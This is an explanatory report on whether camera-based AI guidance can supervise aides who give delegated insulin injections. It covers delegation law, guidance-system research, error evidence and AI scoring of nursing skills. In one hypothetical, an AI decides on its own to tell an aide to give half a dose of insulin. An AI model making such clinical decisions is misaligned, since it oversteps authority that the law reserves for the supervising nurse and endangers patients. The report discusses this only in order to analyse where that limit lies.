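# Can an AI supervise delegated nursing tasks?

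## What nurses owe when they delegate, and what live AI guidance is

In nursing, delegation means that a licensed nurse lets another person perform a specific nursing task outside that person's routine role, while the nurse keeps overall accountability for the patient. The other person is often an aide, a worker without a nursing licence, such as a nursing assistant or home health aide. Nurses delegate in hospitals, nursing homes, schools and private homes. They may delegate only if they assess the patient, make sure the aide is competent, give directions, monitor the task, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the result.

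Live AI guidance is software that monitors a task through a camera and, while the worker performs it, gives the next step, points out errors or signals when to stop. Researchers have mostly tested it on cooking, assembly and exercise. Home care is an obvious further use, because the nurse who delegates a task is often miles away when the aide performs it. For example, an aide might visit a patient with diabetes each morning to give insulin with a pen, with no nurse in the room. The question is how much of the nurse's supervision a camera and an AI model could do, how well they could do it, and whether the law would count it as supervision.

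### Delegation, assignment and the law behind them

Each US state regulates nursing through a nurse practice act, the statute that sets out what nurses may do, and a board of nursing, which writes and enforces the detailed rules. The American Nurses Association (ANA), a professional association, and the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which brings the boards together, also publish joint guidance. Their *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* (2019) took effect on 1 April 2019. The guidelines apply where a state's practice act does not cover a question, and state law prevails wherever the two differ. NCSBN's *Delegation*, a web page for nurses, adds that the rules vary between jurisdictions and that nurses must know their own.

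According to ANA's *Nursing* (2026), the fifth edition of the association's scope and standards of practice, nurses must follow professional standards, state law and employer policy, and the most restrictive rule typically applies. A home-care agency can therefore bar its aides from giving insulin even if state law allows it, but the agency cannot override a state ban.

The 2019 guidelines are still current. ANA's page for them, the *Joint Statement on Delegation* (2019), had the same version in September 2026, and no revision has appeared. The guidelines do not mention AI.

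ANA and NCSBN separate delegation from assignment. An assignment is routine work that already belongs to the worker's role and basic training, such as helping a patient to wash. Delegation covers a specific activity beyond that role, and the worker needs extra training and a competence check to do it. Asking a worker to give insulin normally counts as delegation. The WTCS nursing textbook chapter *Delegation and Supervision* lists injections among the tasks that unlicensed workers may not do unless they have had advanced training and written agency policy allows it. But the same task might count as an assignment for a medication aide whose basic course covered the injection, and ANA and NCSBN concede that the distinction "has been a source of debate for years". In both cases the nurse has to make sure that the work is complete and correct.

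Under the guidelines, a nurse may not delegate clinical reasoning, nursing judgment or critical decision making to anyone without a licence, whatever their training.

### What the employer, the nurse and the aide each owe

Before nurses delegate tasks for any particular patient, the employer appoints a nurse leader to oversee delegation and decide which tasks nurses may delegate, to whom and in what circumstances. The employer writes down these rules, provides training and keeps a record of each worker's competency validation, a documented check that the worker can safely perform a specific task. It must also repeat the check from time to time because people lose skills they seldom use.

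The delegating nurse then decides whether to delegate, weighing the patient's needs and stability, the aide's documented competence and the nurse's ability to supervise. A nurse who thinks delegating would be unsafe should do the task personally. Otherwise, the nurse tells the aide about anything specific to the patient, such as the guidelines' example of a patient who should not have blood drawn from the right arm. The nurse stays available for questions, takes over if the patient's condition requires it, and follows up with both the aide and the patient. The nurse reports any doubts about an aide's competence to the nurse leader.

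The aide has duties too. An aide must refuse a task if the training was inadequate or the task comes up too rarely to do safely. An aide who accepts must carry out the task correctly, document it, report anything unusual and hand it back if the nurse asks. The aide may not pass it on to someone else. ANA and NCSBN say that the aide is responsible for the delegated activity, while the nurse remains accountable for the patient, meaning that the nurse must answer for their own decisions and actions as measured against a standard.

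Nurses learn a shorter version of all this as the Five Rights of Delegation, a checklist that NCSBN published in the mid-1990s and that the 2019 guidelines keep:

- Right task. The activity falls within the aide's job description or the written policies of the workplace, and the employer has supplied any training it requires.
- Right circumstance. The patient is stable. If the patient's condition changes, the aide tells the nurse, who reassesses the situation and whether delegation is still appropriate.
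- Right person. The nurse, the employer and the aide all have to make sure that the aide has the skills and knowledge for the activity.
- Right directions and communication. The nurse gives instructions specific to this patient, including what data to collect, how to collect them and when to report. The aide asks about anything unclear, agrees to do the task, and understands that any change to it requires the nurse's word first.
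- Right supervision and evaluation. The nurse monitors the activity, follows up when it ends, evaluates the outcome for the patient, sees to the documentation and is "ready and available to intervene as necessary".

Live AI guidance bears most directly on supervision, and whether an AI can supervise depends largely on how the word is defined. *Principles for Delegation* (ANA, 2013), an older document on delegating to unlicensed workers, defines supervision as the active process of directing, guiding and influencing the outcome of someone's performance of a task. An AI could conceivably do that. The document also prints NCSBN's definition, which covers guidance, oversight, evaluation and follow-up "by the licensed nurse" and so excludes an AI, however well it monitors the task.

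In their 2019 guidelines, ANA and NCSBN also assume that the nurse is nearby. They give the nurse the final say over delegation because the nurse "is present at the point of care" and so best placed to judge. That is mostly true on a hospital ward but not in the home of the patient with diabetes, where supervision tends to mean a periodic visit, a phone number and the aide's notes. Live AI guidance should therefore be compared both with a nurse at the bedside, as the guidelines assume, and with a nurse available by phone, which is what the aide often has.

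### The insulin example, step by step

ANA's 2013 principles call for a plan of care that records the patient's baseline condition, the "specific unchanging task performance steps", and when and to whom the aide must report a change. A guidance system also needs a fixed list of steps, because it can only detect departures from a procedure that someone has spelled out. For injecting insulin with a pen, the steps are roughly as follows.

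1. Identity. The aide confirms that this is the patient named in the plan.
2. Glucose reading. The aide measures the patient's blood glucose with a finger-stick meter or reads it off a sensor.
3. Comparison with the nurse's written limits. If the reading falls outside them, the aide stops and calls the nurse.
4. Choice of pen. Many patients have two, one with fast-acting and one with long-acting insulin. The aide picks the right one and checks the expiry date.
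5. New needle. The aide fits an unused one for every injection.
6. Priming. With the needle pointing up, the aide dials a small test dose, commonly two units, and presses the plunger until a drop appears. This clears air and shows that the pen works.
7. Dose. The aide dials the ordered number of units.
8. Site. The aide chooses a place on the abdomen, thigh or upper arm, away from the last injection.
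9. Injection. The aide inserts the needle, presses the plunger all the way and holds it for several seconds so that the full dose goes in.
10. Disposal. The needle goes into a sharps container.
11. Record. The aide writes down the reading, the dose, the time and the site.

Before the injection, the aide can still correct a wrong pen or a wrong number on the dial. Once the aide presses the plunger, nobody can take the insulin out again, and too much of it can lower the patient's glucose dangerously. A warning about the wrong pen that comes ten seconds late is nearly as useful as a prompt one if the aide is still fitting the needle, but useless if the plunger is already down.

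A nurse may delegate up to the point of comparing a reading with the limits the nurse has set, which takes no nursing judgment. Nursing judgment is needed to decide what to do about a reading outside those limits, or about a patient whose reading is fine but who has eaten very little breakfast.

### How live AI guidance works

The camera usually sits on the worker's head or chest, often in a pair of smart glasses, and records what engineers call egocentric, or first-person, video. An advantage is that the hands and whatever they hold tend to fill the middle of the picture. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (Zamani and Ziaeetabar, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes the drawbacks. The picture blurs and shakes when the head turns, and the hands often hide what matters. With an insulin pen, for example, a thumb could cover the dose window. According to the survey, current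 models identify visible objects more reliably than they interpret actions.

A live model commonly receives a series of still images rather than continuous video. Google's Live API, which lets apps interact with its models in real time, takes one image per second, according to the documentation for Firebase, Google's platform for app developers. At that rate, a quick turn of the dial can happen between two images, but the number where the dial stops will still appear if nothing covers it.

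These images go to a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text. *GuideMe* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 2,458 videos for testing such models, describes the job as a loop of instructing, observing and correcting. At each moment in the test, the model receives the last 60 seconds of video and a transcript of what the assistant has said so far. It outputs either the single word "Silent" or a message that gives the next instruction, confirms that the step is done, or names a mistake and its remedy. The 60-second window would be a limitation in the insulin example. If the aide talks with the patient for more than a minute between priming the pen and dialling the dose, the model no longer has the video of the priming, and it cannot tell whether the priming happened unless the assistant remarked on it at the time.

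One remedy is to keep a running record of the task. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a guidance agent built around such a record, which holds the actions the agent has observed, what the user and the system have said, and which steps are complete. One component updates the record from selected video frames. Another separates remarks that need a reply, such as "Is this the right pen?", from those that don't, such as "I'm putting the needle on now." A third uses the record to decide whether to speak, when, and what to say. The agent keeps watching while it speaks and drops any message that has become out of date. It typically began to answer questions about 1.2 seconds after the user stopped talking.

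Choosing when to stay silent is hard. Every few seconds, the assistant has to judge whether the step is complete and whether a mistake has occurred (Chen, 2026, *Speak When You See It*). A premature "done" sends the person on too early, and a false alarm interrupts work that was going well. Zhao and colleagues studied recordings in which a human instructor watched someone's first-person view remotely and talked them through a task. Only 12.9% of completed steps needed a comment from the instructor when users had the recipe in advance and could largely work alone, compared with 65.9% when users depended on the instructor. An aide who has passed a competency validation ought to resemble the first group, and will soon ignore a system that narrates every step.

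The same researchers replaced their agent's decision component with a model that repeatedly judged whether to speak. In the self-paced recordings, unprompted remarks rose from 1.3 to 14.8 a minute, and more than 60% of them were repeats. However, the version that spoke more also delivered more of the necessary help in time. Both versions performed far worse than the human instructors. The models that Liu and colleagues tested were much better at giving instructions than at catching errors.

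Live AI guidance has begun to reach care. *Meet Wispy, the AI assistant helping people with dementia* (Elton, 2026) describes CrossSense, smart glasses that identify objects and guide people with dementia through daily activities. The wearer is the person who needs care, and no nurse has delegated anything. The survey *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) considers similar guidance for clinicians and caregivers who cannot turn to another device while their hands are busy. It warns that errors of perception or timing can directly affect the quality of care.

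### Receiving a task and supervising one

Nurse educators have already applied the Five Rights to AI, but with the AI in the aide's place. Blomquist, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering Faculty to Incorporate Large Language Models in Nursing Education*, proposed the checklist as a way to teach students at Boise State University and elsewhere when to use a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The student asks whether the model is the right tool for the task and who will check its output, then delegates the work and supervises it. In *AI in the classroom?*, Boise State University's account of the project, Blomquist says the framework's strength is the supervision and two-way communication it requires. The proposal is a teaching method presented without a trial, but its logic is sound as far as it goes, because a human supervises throughout.

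In the insulin example the roles are reversed, with a human performing the task and an AI watching. The Five Rights help less here because they cover whether the task, the patient and the worker are suitable, while the supervisor's fitness is left to the nursing licence. The checklist doesn't cover whether the supervisor can read the dose window or recognise when a nurse is needed.

The 2019 ANA and NCSBN guidelines leave little room for saving the framework by treating supervision itself as a task the nurse delegates to the AI. They define the recipient of a delegated task as a nurse or an assistive worker who is competent to perform it and verbally accepts the responsibility. They also exclude nursing judgment from delegation, and much of supervision is nursing judgment. Software can produce a statement of acceptance, but regulators would have to decide whether it can be held accountable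 for the result.

### Three arrangements

How much depends on the AI varies with who else is watching. Suppose the nurse's written limits allow the usual dose for readings between 100 and 250 milligrams per decilitre, and this morning the meter shows 64, which is low enough to be dangerous in itself.

In one arrangement, the AI assists a supervising nurse. The nurse watches the visit by video, perhaps along with several other visits, and the system flags the blood sugar reading. The nurse tells the aide to hold the insulin and explains what to do for the patient. If the system misses the reading, the nurse may still see it.

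In another, the AI supervises with a nurse on call, and nobody with a licence is watching. The system compares the reading with the limits, tells the aide to stop and rings the nurse, who joins remotely. The nurse's part is ordinary practice. ANA's 2026 standards recognise virtual nursing, which is nursing care through remote technology, and hold the nurse to the practice act of the state where the patient is. The weak point is that the nurse can help only if called. If the system misreads 64 as 164 and the aide trusts it, nobody will call the nurse.

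The remaining possibility is that the AI supervises alone. It can tell the aide to stop, but no nurse is there to decide what happens next. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), another survey of smart glasses, distinguishes training aids from clinical guidance, which requires professional oversight, validated content, controlled updates and an explicit way to escalate when events fall outside what the system supports. An AI that supervises alone has no professional overseeing it during the task and nobody to escalate to except the emergency services. Reading the record that evening counts as following up, one of the delegating nurse's duties, but it comes too late to replace the others.

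The software could be identical in all three.

### The test for each duty

For each duty a delegating nurse owes, it makes sense to ask whether an AI can perform the required act, how reliably it does so, and whether the law accepts the act from an AI. An AI might read the dose window more consistently than a tired nurse on a video call, but its check would not count as supervision in a state that requires a licensed nurse to supervise. Another state might let a nurse rely on a monitoring tool that nobody has tested on insulin pens.

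Measuring reliability takes at least two figures. The miss rate is the share of real errors that the system does not flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of correctly performed tasks that it flags as wrong. Both are needed because a system that never flags anything has no false alarms but misses every error. A miss rate that is tolerable when a nurse is watching the same picture may be far too high when the AI is monitoring alone.

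## Deciding whether this task may be delegated for this patient

Before an aide gives an insulin injection, a nurse has to decide whether to delegate it. The nurse asks whether the law and the employer permit an aide to give the injection, and whether this patient is stable enough for an aide to do it without a nurse in the room. These are the "right task" and "right circumstance" in the Five Rights of Delegation. Anyone can look up most of the answer to the first question, but the second requires assessing the patient.

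The rules vary widely between states. A 2006 study found that 24 states barred nurses from delegating medication administration in assisted living and 22 allowed it, according to the systematic review *Delegation of medication administration from registered nurses to non-registered support workers* (Shore, Maben and colleagues, 2022). Washington is a good example because its rules specifically address insulin.

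### Washington's rules for insulin

Under Washington's delegation statute, *RCW 18.79.260*, registered nurses may not delegate giving medicines, or anything that pierces the skin, unless an exception applies. One exception lets a nurse delegate insulin injections to a nursing assistant or a certified home care aide in private homes and community settings such as assisted living. Insulin is the only medicine these aides may inject. They may use a syringe or a pen but not a continuous pump, according to *Medication administration and nurse delegation in assisted living*, guidance from WHCA, a trade association of care providers.

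In Washington, an aide may inject insulin in a patient's home even when no nurse is nearby. The exception that allows this does not extend to hospitals or skilled nursing facilities, presumably because they have nurses to give the injections.

The patient's condition must be "stable and predictable". The statute defines this as a clinical and behavioral status that is known and does not require a registered nurse's frequent presence and evaluation. *WAC 246-840-920*, part of the Washington Administrative Code, adds that the status must be "nonfluctuating and consistent". A dying patient can still qualify if the decline is expected, and so can a patient on sliding-scale insulin, where a written table sets each dose according to the glucose reading.

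That still leaves much for the nurse to decide. A patient whose morning readings have stayed between 120 and 180 for months is an easy case, but one who had two low readings last week, after a change of dose, is harder. The Washington State Nurses Association's *Research exploring nursing delegation* describes a project by researchers who thought the legal definition could be clearer and developed a standard assessment tool to go with it.

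The Washington Administrative Code sets out the detailed criteria in *WAC 246-840-930*. The nurse discusses the delegation with the patient or the patient's representative, including how much training the aide has, and obtains written consent. Verbal consent is enough at first if the nurse documents it and obtains written consent within 30 days. The patient consents only once, so a later change of nurse, aide or task needs no new form. It would be a stretch to read a patient's consent to an aide giving injections as consent to a company recording them on camera.

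The aide must have completed general training in delegated care and a further course on diabetes, and must be willing and able to do the task without a nurse on the premises. An aide who can do the task safely only with software monitoring arguably does not meet that last requirement.

The nurse records the reasons for delegating and writes instructions for this aide and this patient. Neither the nurse nor the aide may transfer these instructions to anyone else. They set out the steps, the risks, the interactions with other medicines, and when the aide must contact the nurse, the prescriber or the emergency services. They also cover changes to the prescriber's order. The nurse verifies the change and tells the aide whether the injection is still delegated. A guidance system would need the same update at the same time, or it would coach the aide to give the old dose.

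After teaching the aide to give the injection and confirming that the aide can do it, the nurse must supervise and evaluate the aide at least every two weeks for the first four weeks and at least every 90 days after that. Until July 2024, the checks in the first four weeks were weekly. The Washington State Board of Nursing's *Delegation of glucose monitoring and testing by a registered nurse (RN)* (2024) proposed the longer interval, and the board's order, *WSR 24-13-079* (2024), adopted it. Unless federal rules require additional visits, an aide who injects once a day can give about 90 doses between the later checks.

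The statute forbids coercing a nurse to delegate and protects a nurse who refuses on safety grounds from reprisals by the employer. But the pressure can be subtle. Shore and colleagues found signs of covert coercion, either to delegate or to accept delegated tasks, in three of the studies they reviewed. An agency that has paid for AI guidance will also be able to argue to a reluctant nurse that the aide won't really be alone, though the nurse may still refuse.

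Washington's administrative code includes a decision tree for delegation (*WAC 246-840-940*). The first questions are whether the patient lives in an eligible setting and whether the patient has consented, and software could answer both from the agency's records. The next question is whether the registered nurse has completed an assessment of the patient's needs. If not, the nurse has to do one before going further.

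### Following a rule and using judgment

Under the statute, "Acts that require nursing judgment shall not be delegated," whatever the setting or the medicine. The Washington Administrative Code (*WAC 246-840-910*) repeats this ban and also prohibits delegating sterile procedures and the care of central lines, which are tubes into a large vein. The rationale is that nurses' education prepares them to weigh facts that nobody listed in advance, and that they must answer to the board if they weigh them badly.

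An instruction such as "if glucose is below 100, do not inject, and call me" requires no judgment from the aide, because the nurse used that judgment when writing it, based on the prescriber's order. Such instructions can also cover a dose that changes from day to day. A sliding scale might call for two units of insulin at readings from 151 to 200 and four units from 201 to 250, so the aide looks up the dose rather than choosing it.

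The statute lists an even simpler step, "verbal verification of insulin dosage for sight-impaired individuals", among the care tasks that do not require a nursing assistant or certified aide, so a neighbor could read the dose aloud. The legislature was thinking of people, but if reading a dose window requires no credential, an AI that reads one is far from practising nursing.

The task requires judgment when the instruction leaves out something that matters. Suppose the meter shows 130, well within the limits, but the patient has been vomiting since dawn. An aide following the instruction would inject the insulin, but a nurse would want to know which insulin is due, whether the patient can keep any food down and what the prescriber advises. The nurse could have written "call me if the patient has vomited", and could add similar lines for missed meals and new confusion. But no list covers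 every case, so someone has to notice when the patient's situation is unlike anything on it. In Washington, the aide's job is to observe the patient and report to the nurse, who decides what the observations mean.

A nurse may write a sliding scale with five rows because she can check every row before the first injection. An AI model could be seen as a much longer set of instructions, like a table with five million rows, but a model that weighs the reading, the breakfast and the patient's manner will produce answers that no nurse approved beforehand. Choosing among such answers is the part of the work that the statute reserves for nurses. If the model chose well, that would be a good reason to change the law, but the current ban depends on the kind of act, not on how well it is performed.

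Which tasks nurses should be allowed to delegate is still politically contested. In 2026 Washington's Board of Nursing asked the legislature to loosen the delegation statute. The Washington House Committee on Health Care & Wellness' *House Bill Report HB 2425* (2026) describes a bill that would have dropped the special requirements for insulin and let trained aides give other injections under the skin, in any setting, while keeping the ban on delegating judgment. An opponent from the Washington State Association for Justice testified that injections and glucose tests themselves require nursing judgment and the ability to respond immediately to complications. On that view, the existing insulin exception is a mistake. LegiList's tracker page *HB 2425* (2026) lists the bill's last recorded action as a referral to the Rules Committee on 3 February 2026.

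Another bill, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2155* (2026), did pass and has been in force since 11 June 2026. Under it, a person may practise as a registered nurse only if "that human person" holds a license, and no "nonhuman entity" may use the title of nurse. WSNA's *Sorry AI, you can't call yourself a nurse* (2026) presents the law as reserving nursing services, as well as titles, for licensed humans. The text is narrower for software, because the ban on unlicensed practice applies to persons and the law expressly bars nonhuman entities only from using the titles. But it does not support the idea that an AI could make the nurse's decision to delegate.

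### How safe delegated medicines are

The evidence is too weak to show whether aides give medicines as safely as nurses do. If they did, the nurse's decision and the supervision that follows it would matter less. Shore and colleagues found 20 studies from five countries and scored their methods at an average of 25 out of 48. Four of the studies examined errors, and their results conflict.

- In Swedish municipal care, 31 of 68 recorded medication errors involved medicines that nurses had delegated. Without the number of doses that aides and nurses each gave, this says little about who is safer.
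- In American assisted living, observers recorded 1,373 errors in 4,866 observations of unlicensed staff, or 28%. Most were doses given at the wrong time, and without those the rate falls to about 8%. The researchers rated four errors as potentially harmful.
- In six Arizona nursing homes, the error rate fell from 10.4% to 6.6% after medication technicians, who are unlicensed workers trained to give medicines, joined the staff. The technicians' own rate was about 6%, while registered nurses' was under 3%.
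- Across nursing homes in 23 states, those that employed medication technicians did worse on medication errors than those that did not, by 10% to 7%.

The comparison across 23 states may reflect conditions in the homes more than the technicians' work, since a home short of nurses is prone to mistakes for other reasons. Timing errors look harmless in the assisted-living figures but matter more with fast-acting insulin, because it has to be timed to a meal.

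Four other studies in the review concerned insulin. In all four, British services evaluated their own programs, and the studies received the four lowest quality scores of the 20, between 7 and 11. They do provide evidence on workload. In one, two support workers made 47 visits to four patients over 12 weeks, which freed 80 hours of nurses' time. Staff thought that patients got their insulin more promptly, but nobody measured this. There is therefore almost no direct evidence on safety for the task in the running example.

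*Evaluation of a support worker role* (Lee, Beanland and colleagues, 2015) is better evidence that nurses can select suitable patients than that aides are as safe as nurses. It followed an Australian home-nursing service that trained eight aides to help older people with tablets and creams. Nurses chose low-risk clients, and the aides gave no injections. The aides' medicine visits rose from 43 in a three-month period to 714 in the same months a year later, with no reported medication incidents involving an aide. But the whole service reported only 34 incidents in 21,552 visits. At that rate, one would expect only about one incident in 714 visits, so the aides' count of zero could easily be luck.

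For *Errors linked to medication management in nursing homes*, Bengtsson, Ivarsson Ekedahl and Sjöström (2021) interviewed 21 nurses and unlicensed staff in Sweden. One senior nurse said that when a resident becomes dizzy or gets a rash, the staff may not connect it with a drug, because their task is to read the list, hand over the medicine and sign. Staff also described offering residents a dose they had already had, and relying on memory after a prescription had changed.

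Nurses may lack current information about a patient. The six home-care nurses interviewed for *Controlling the Uncontrollable* (Bielsten, Odzakovic and colleagues, 2022) described a "hunt" for current medication lists, because hospitals and clinics kept separate records. Sometimes they learned that a patient had left hospital only when a care worker rang to ask whether they knew. A nurse may therefore still consider a patient stable when the hospital has just changed half the prescriptions.

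### What a camera can learn about the patient

Live AI guidance could help with some of these problems. It can keep a log that shows this morning's dose and go through the full list every time. But the decision to delegate, and the daily check that it's still right, depend on the patient as well as on how the aide uses the pen. A camera on the aide's head records only what the aide happens to look at, and the microphone records only what somebody says aloud.

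| What the nurse would want to know | What the system may pick up | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose | The number on the meter | Whether the level is falling, unless the patient wears a sensor that shows the trend |
| Food | A plate or bowl in view | How much the patient ate before the aide came |
| Earlier insulin | A used needle on the table | A dose that a daughter gave an hour ago and did not write down |
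| Confusion | Slow or muddled answers | Whether this is new for this patient |
| Symptoms of low glucose | Sweating, trembling | Dizziness, hunger, a racing heart |
| Injection site | Bruising or redness | Lumps under the skin, which the aide has to feel for |
| Current orders | The plan on file | A change that a doctor made yesterday and nobody passed on |

Better cameras would not fix much of this. The daughter's dose left no trace in the room, so even a perfect video of the visit would show the aide injecting insulin correctly, without showing that the patient had already had a dose. An electronic pen that logs its own doses would reveal the earlier one, if the daughter used that pen. Confusion can be observed during the visit, but a system needs a baseline to tell whether it is new. It could compare today's speech with recordings from last week, although a bad night or a missing hearing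 aid might produce the same difference.

Often the simplest remedy is for the system to prompt the aide to ask whether the patient has eaten, whether anyone has already given insulin today and whether the patient feels unwell. The answers can provide facts that no camera can capture, though they depend on the patient's memory and the aide's attention.

### An AI that leads the examination

A small experiment with simulated stroke patients shows how well this kind of questioning can work. *Voice-guided Orchestrated Intelligence for Clinical Evaluation (VOICE)* (Acosta, Adams et al., 2025) describes a phone-based voice assistant that guides an untrained person through a stroke examination. It follows FAST-ED, a scale that scores facial droop, arm weakness, speech, eye movement and whether patients are aware of their own weakness. The assistant might prompt the user to have the patient raise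 both arms for ten seconds, then ask whether either arm drifted down. The phone also recorded the face and arm tests on video for a doctor to watch later, but the AI did not analyze the video and relied on what the user reported.

Three volunteers without medical training used the system to examine ten actors following scripts written by a neurologist. Examinations took a little over six minutes on average. The system scored 42 of 50 individual signs correctly (84%), but got the total score right for only five of the ten patients. It recognized six of the seven strokes, and three of the four that probably involved a blocked large artery, the kind for which the choice of hospital matters most. It also classed two of the three patients without a stroke as having one.

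With so few patients, the individual mistakes are more instructive than the percentages. In one case the assistant skipped a test. In another it recorded arm weakness after the user had said there was none. When a user mentioned a diabetes medicine, it entered a blood thinner that the patient wasn't taking, an error that could affect whether doctors give a clot-dissolving drug. The stroke it missed caused dizziness and double vision, which FAST-ED was not designed to catch. Despite these mistakes, the volunteers' median confidence in the results was 4.5 out of 5.

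The system ran on OpenAI models from December 2024 and January 2025, and a current model would probably make fewer errors such as the invented medicine. The missed stroke is harder to blame on the model, because the assistant carried out the examination its designers had specified. That examination did not cover the patient's problem, much as a glucose check does not explain the vomiting of a patient whose reading is 130.

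The researchers also gave the ten reports, with transcripts and videos, to an experienced stroke physician who did not know the intended diagnoses. The physician reached the right diagnosis every time, even where the AI's conclusion was wrong, so the AI and the volunteers had gathered enough information for an expert to make the diagnosis. But the physician was at least moderately confident about using the report for a first treatment decision in only four cases, partly because the reports contained errors.

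### Gathering facts and deciding

For the insulin patient, this suggests using the AI to collect facts and leaving the decision to the nurse. Before the nurse delegates, the system could assemble the consent form, the aide's certificates and a month of glucose readings. Once the visits begin, it could ask the aide the same few questions every morning and record the answers. In Washington, 90 days can pass between a nurse's checks, and a patient who was stable at one may become unstable before the next. In that time, the nurse could easily miss three low readings in a fortnight or several uneaten breakfasts in a row, either of which would be a good reason to reassess early.

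None of the studies above tested that use, and it would let the AI make part of the decision, because the AI would choose which facts the nurse sees. If it sends only a daily line reading "patient stable", the nurse is approving the AI's judgment without seeing the evidence for it. The stroke physician could correct the AI's scores because the videos and transcripts came with them. A nurse would likewise need the picture of the meter, the patient's own words, and a note of anything the aide did not ask.

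The same distinction applies during the visit. If the reading is 64, the system can apply the nurse's limits and tell the aide not to inject, because the nurse settled that case in advance. If the reading is 130 and the patient is vomiting, it can report the vomiting and tell the aide to wait for the nurse. If it instead tells the aide to give half the dose, it has made a decision that Washington's nurses may not delegate, even to a trained aide.

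## Checking that the worker is competent

Even when a patient is stable enough for an aide to give insulin, the nurse needs to know that this particular aide can do it. The usual evidence is a competency validation, which checks that the aide can do that specific task. Passing the check for finger-stick glucose tests doesn't show that an aide can use an insulin pen. ANA and NCSBN also expect the check to suit the type of worker, so a licensed practical nurse and an aide might be checked differently on the same pen. The check follows the training, and a nurse who has never met the aide can look up the result in the employer's records.

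The employer has to repeat the check because skills fade, but ANA and NCSBN give no figures for how quickly this happens and don't specify how often to repeat the check. An aide whose only patient with diabetes has been in hospital for two months could be badly out of practice even though the aide's certificate is still valid.

### The federal test for home health aides

US home health agencies that take part in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, must follow a federal regulation on aides, 42 CFR 484.80. The training course takes at least 75 hours, including at least 16 in the classroom followed by at least 16 of supervised practice. But an aide can also qualify by passing the competency evaluation without taking the course, so it matters a good deal how strict the evaluation is.

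A registered nurse has to perform the evaluation, consulting other professionals where appropriate. For some skills, according to the guidance for inspectors from CMS (2024), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the nurse must watch the candidate carry out each task "in its entirety":

- communication, including reading, writing and reporting clinical information aloud
- taking and recording temperature, pulse and breathing rate
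- personal hygiene, such as bed baths, shampooing, mouth care and toileting
- helping the patient to move and walk safely
- positioning the patient and moving the joints through their normal range

For the other subjects, among them infection control and recognizing emergencies, the nurse may use a written or oral exam instead.

The candidate performs the observed tasks on a patient or a "pseudo-patient", either a person trained to play the part or a computerized mannequin. The pseudo-patient must respond to the candidate and resemble the agency's patients in age, frailty and mental state. A simulated home must include the distractions of a real one.

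If the nurse rates an aide unsatisfactory in a task, the aide may perform it only under a registered nurse's direct supervision until the aide has retrained and passed another evaluation. An aide rated unsatisfactory in more than one required area fails the whole evaluation. Aides who go 24 months without paid work as an aide must qualify again. CMS's *Revised Appendix B, Interpretive Guidelines for Home Health Agencies* (2026) changed other parts of the guidance but not the part on aides.

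Injecting insulin is not on the federal list of skills that a nurse must watch an aide perform, though washing a patient's hair is. Insulin falls under "any other task" that an agency chooses to give its aides where state law allows. Agencies may test these tasks by written or oral exam, but they must document how they taught and tested them. Washington requires the delegating nurse to teach the injection and confirm that the aide can do it, and the stricter rule applies wherever state and federal requirements differ. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Condition of participation* (2020) describes aides' medication duties as assistance with medicines that patients ordinarily take themselves. That wording fits steadying a patient's hand on the pen better than giving the whole injection.

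An AI cannot perform the federal evaluation because the regulation requires a registered nurse to do it. Daily coaching from an AI also would not count by itself towards the 12 hours of further training each aide needs every year. Aides may do that training during a visit if the patient agrees, but CMS expects a registered nurse to approve the content and attend.

### Scoring nursing skills from video

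Software could still give the nurse evidence. Human examiners are expensive and do not always agree, so a program that applied the same standard to every candidate would be useful even if a nurse made the final decision. Two research groups have tried to assess nursing skills from video, but their results are discouraging for automatic pass-or-fail grading.

*Automated Procedural Analysis via Video-Language Models for AI-assisted Nursing Skills Assessment* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training an existing vision-language model on a public collection of roughly 1,500 nursing videos covering 51 procedures. The model has about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Training raised the share of test videos in which it named the procedure correctly from 5.9% to 31.4%. Although an examiner would already know which procedure the candidate was attempting, a model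 that misnames it in about two-thirds of videos is unlikely to judge the details well.

The researchers also tested whether the model could detect a missing step. They had no examples of real mistakes, so they simulated omissions by replacing the frames of one step with blank ones. The best version reached an F1 score of 0.620. F1 combines recall, the share of omissions that the model finds, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. The formula is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so the score is low if either figure is low.

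Recall here was 0.873, so the model missed about 13% of the omissions. If an agency used it to test aides, roughly one in eight of those who skipped a step would pass. Precision was only 0.480, so more than half of the flags were false, and an agency that failed every candidate the model flagged would mostly fail people who had skipped nothing.

The result may be weaker still. F1 depends on how many of the test clips had a step missing. If half of them did, a program that flagged every clip would score 0.67, and the trained model would have wrongly flagged about 95% of the complete procedures. Across the versions the researchers compared, recall ranged from 17% to 87% while precision stayed between 46% and 54%. One would expect this if training mostly changed how often the model flagged clips and did little to improve its ability to tell a complete procedure from an incomplete one.

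Real omissions also look different from the artificial ones. When an aide forgets to prime the pen, the next step follows without a blank stretch in the video. The paper's abstract calls the error detection reliable, which seems inconsistent with these figures. Its conclusion is more cautious and suggests that such systems may at first supplement human assessors.

*AI-Assisted Competency Assessment from Egocentric Video in Simulation-Based Nursing Education* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied real performances by 22 nursing students at Vanderbilt University. Each student wore camera glasses while treating a mannequin that represented a feverish toddler with croup. The student had to calculate a dose of acetaminophen from the child's weight and give 4.5 milliliters by mouth. An instructor rated each student on 23 behaviors, but the researchers based their competency score on the 11 that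 a viewer could see, because the software worked from silent video.

The software compared each frame of a student's video with labeled examples from the other 21 students, then labeled the frame as one of 16 actions, such as checking the wristband or preparing the medicine, or as none of them. At its best, it labeled about 66% of frames correctly. The researchers then compared how well the software recognized each student's actions with the instructor's rating of that student.

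The researchers used a rank correlation, rho, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, −1 when one reverses the other and 0 when they are unrelated. Rho was −0.524, so the software tended to do worse on the better students. If there were no real relationship, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 1.2% of the time. The correlation remained after the researchers adjusted for video length and five other possible explanations, but with only 22 students, they still call the finding exploratory.

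Good students' work was probably harder to recognize because it was less uniform. The weaker students kept going back to the bedside monitor, which looks much the same every time and is easy to recognize. The stronger ones examined the child more and, the researchers suggest, added safety checks that made their work more varied. Confirming the patient's identity was one of the behaviors most closely linked to poor recognition.

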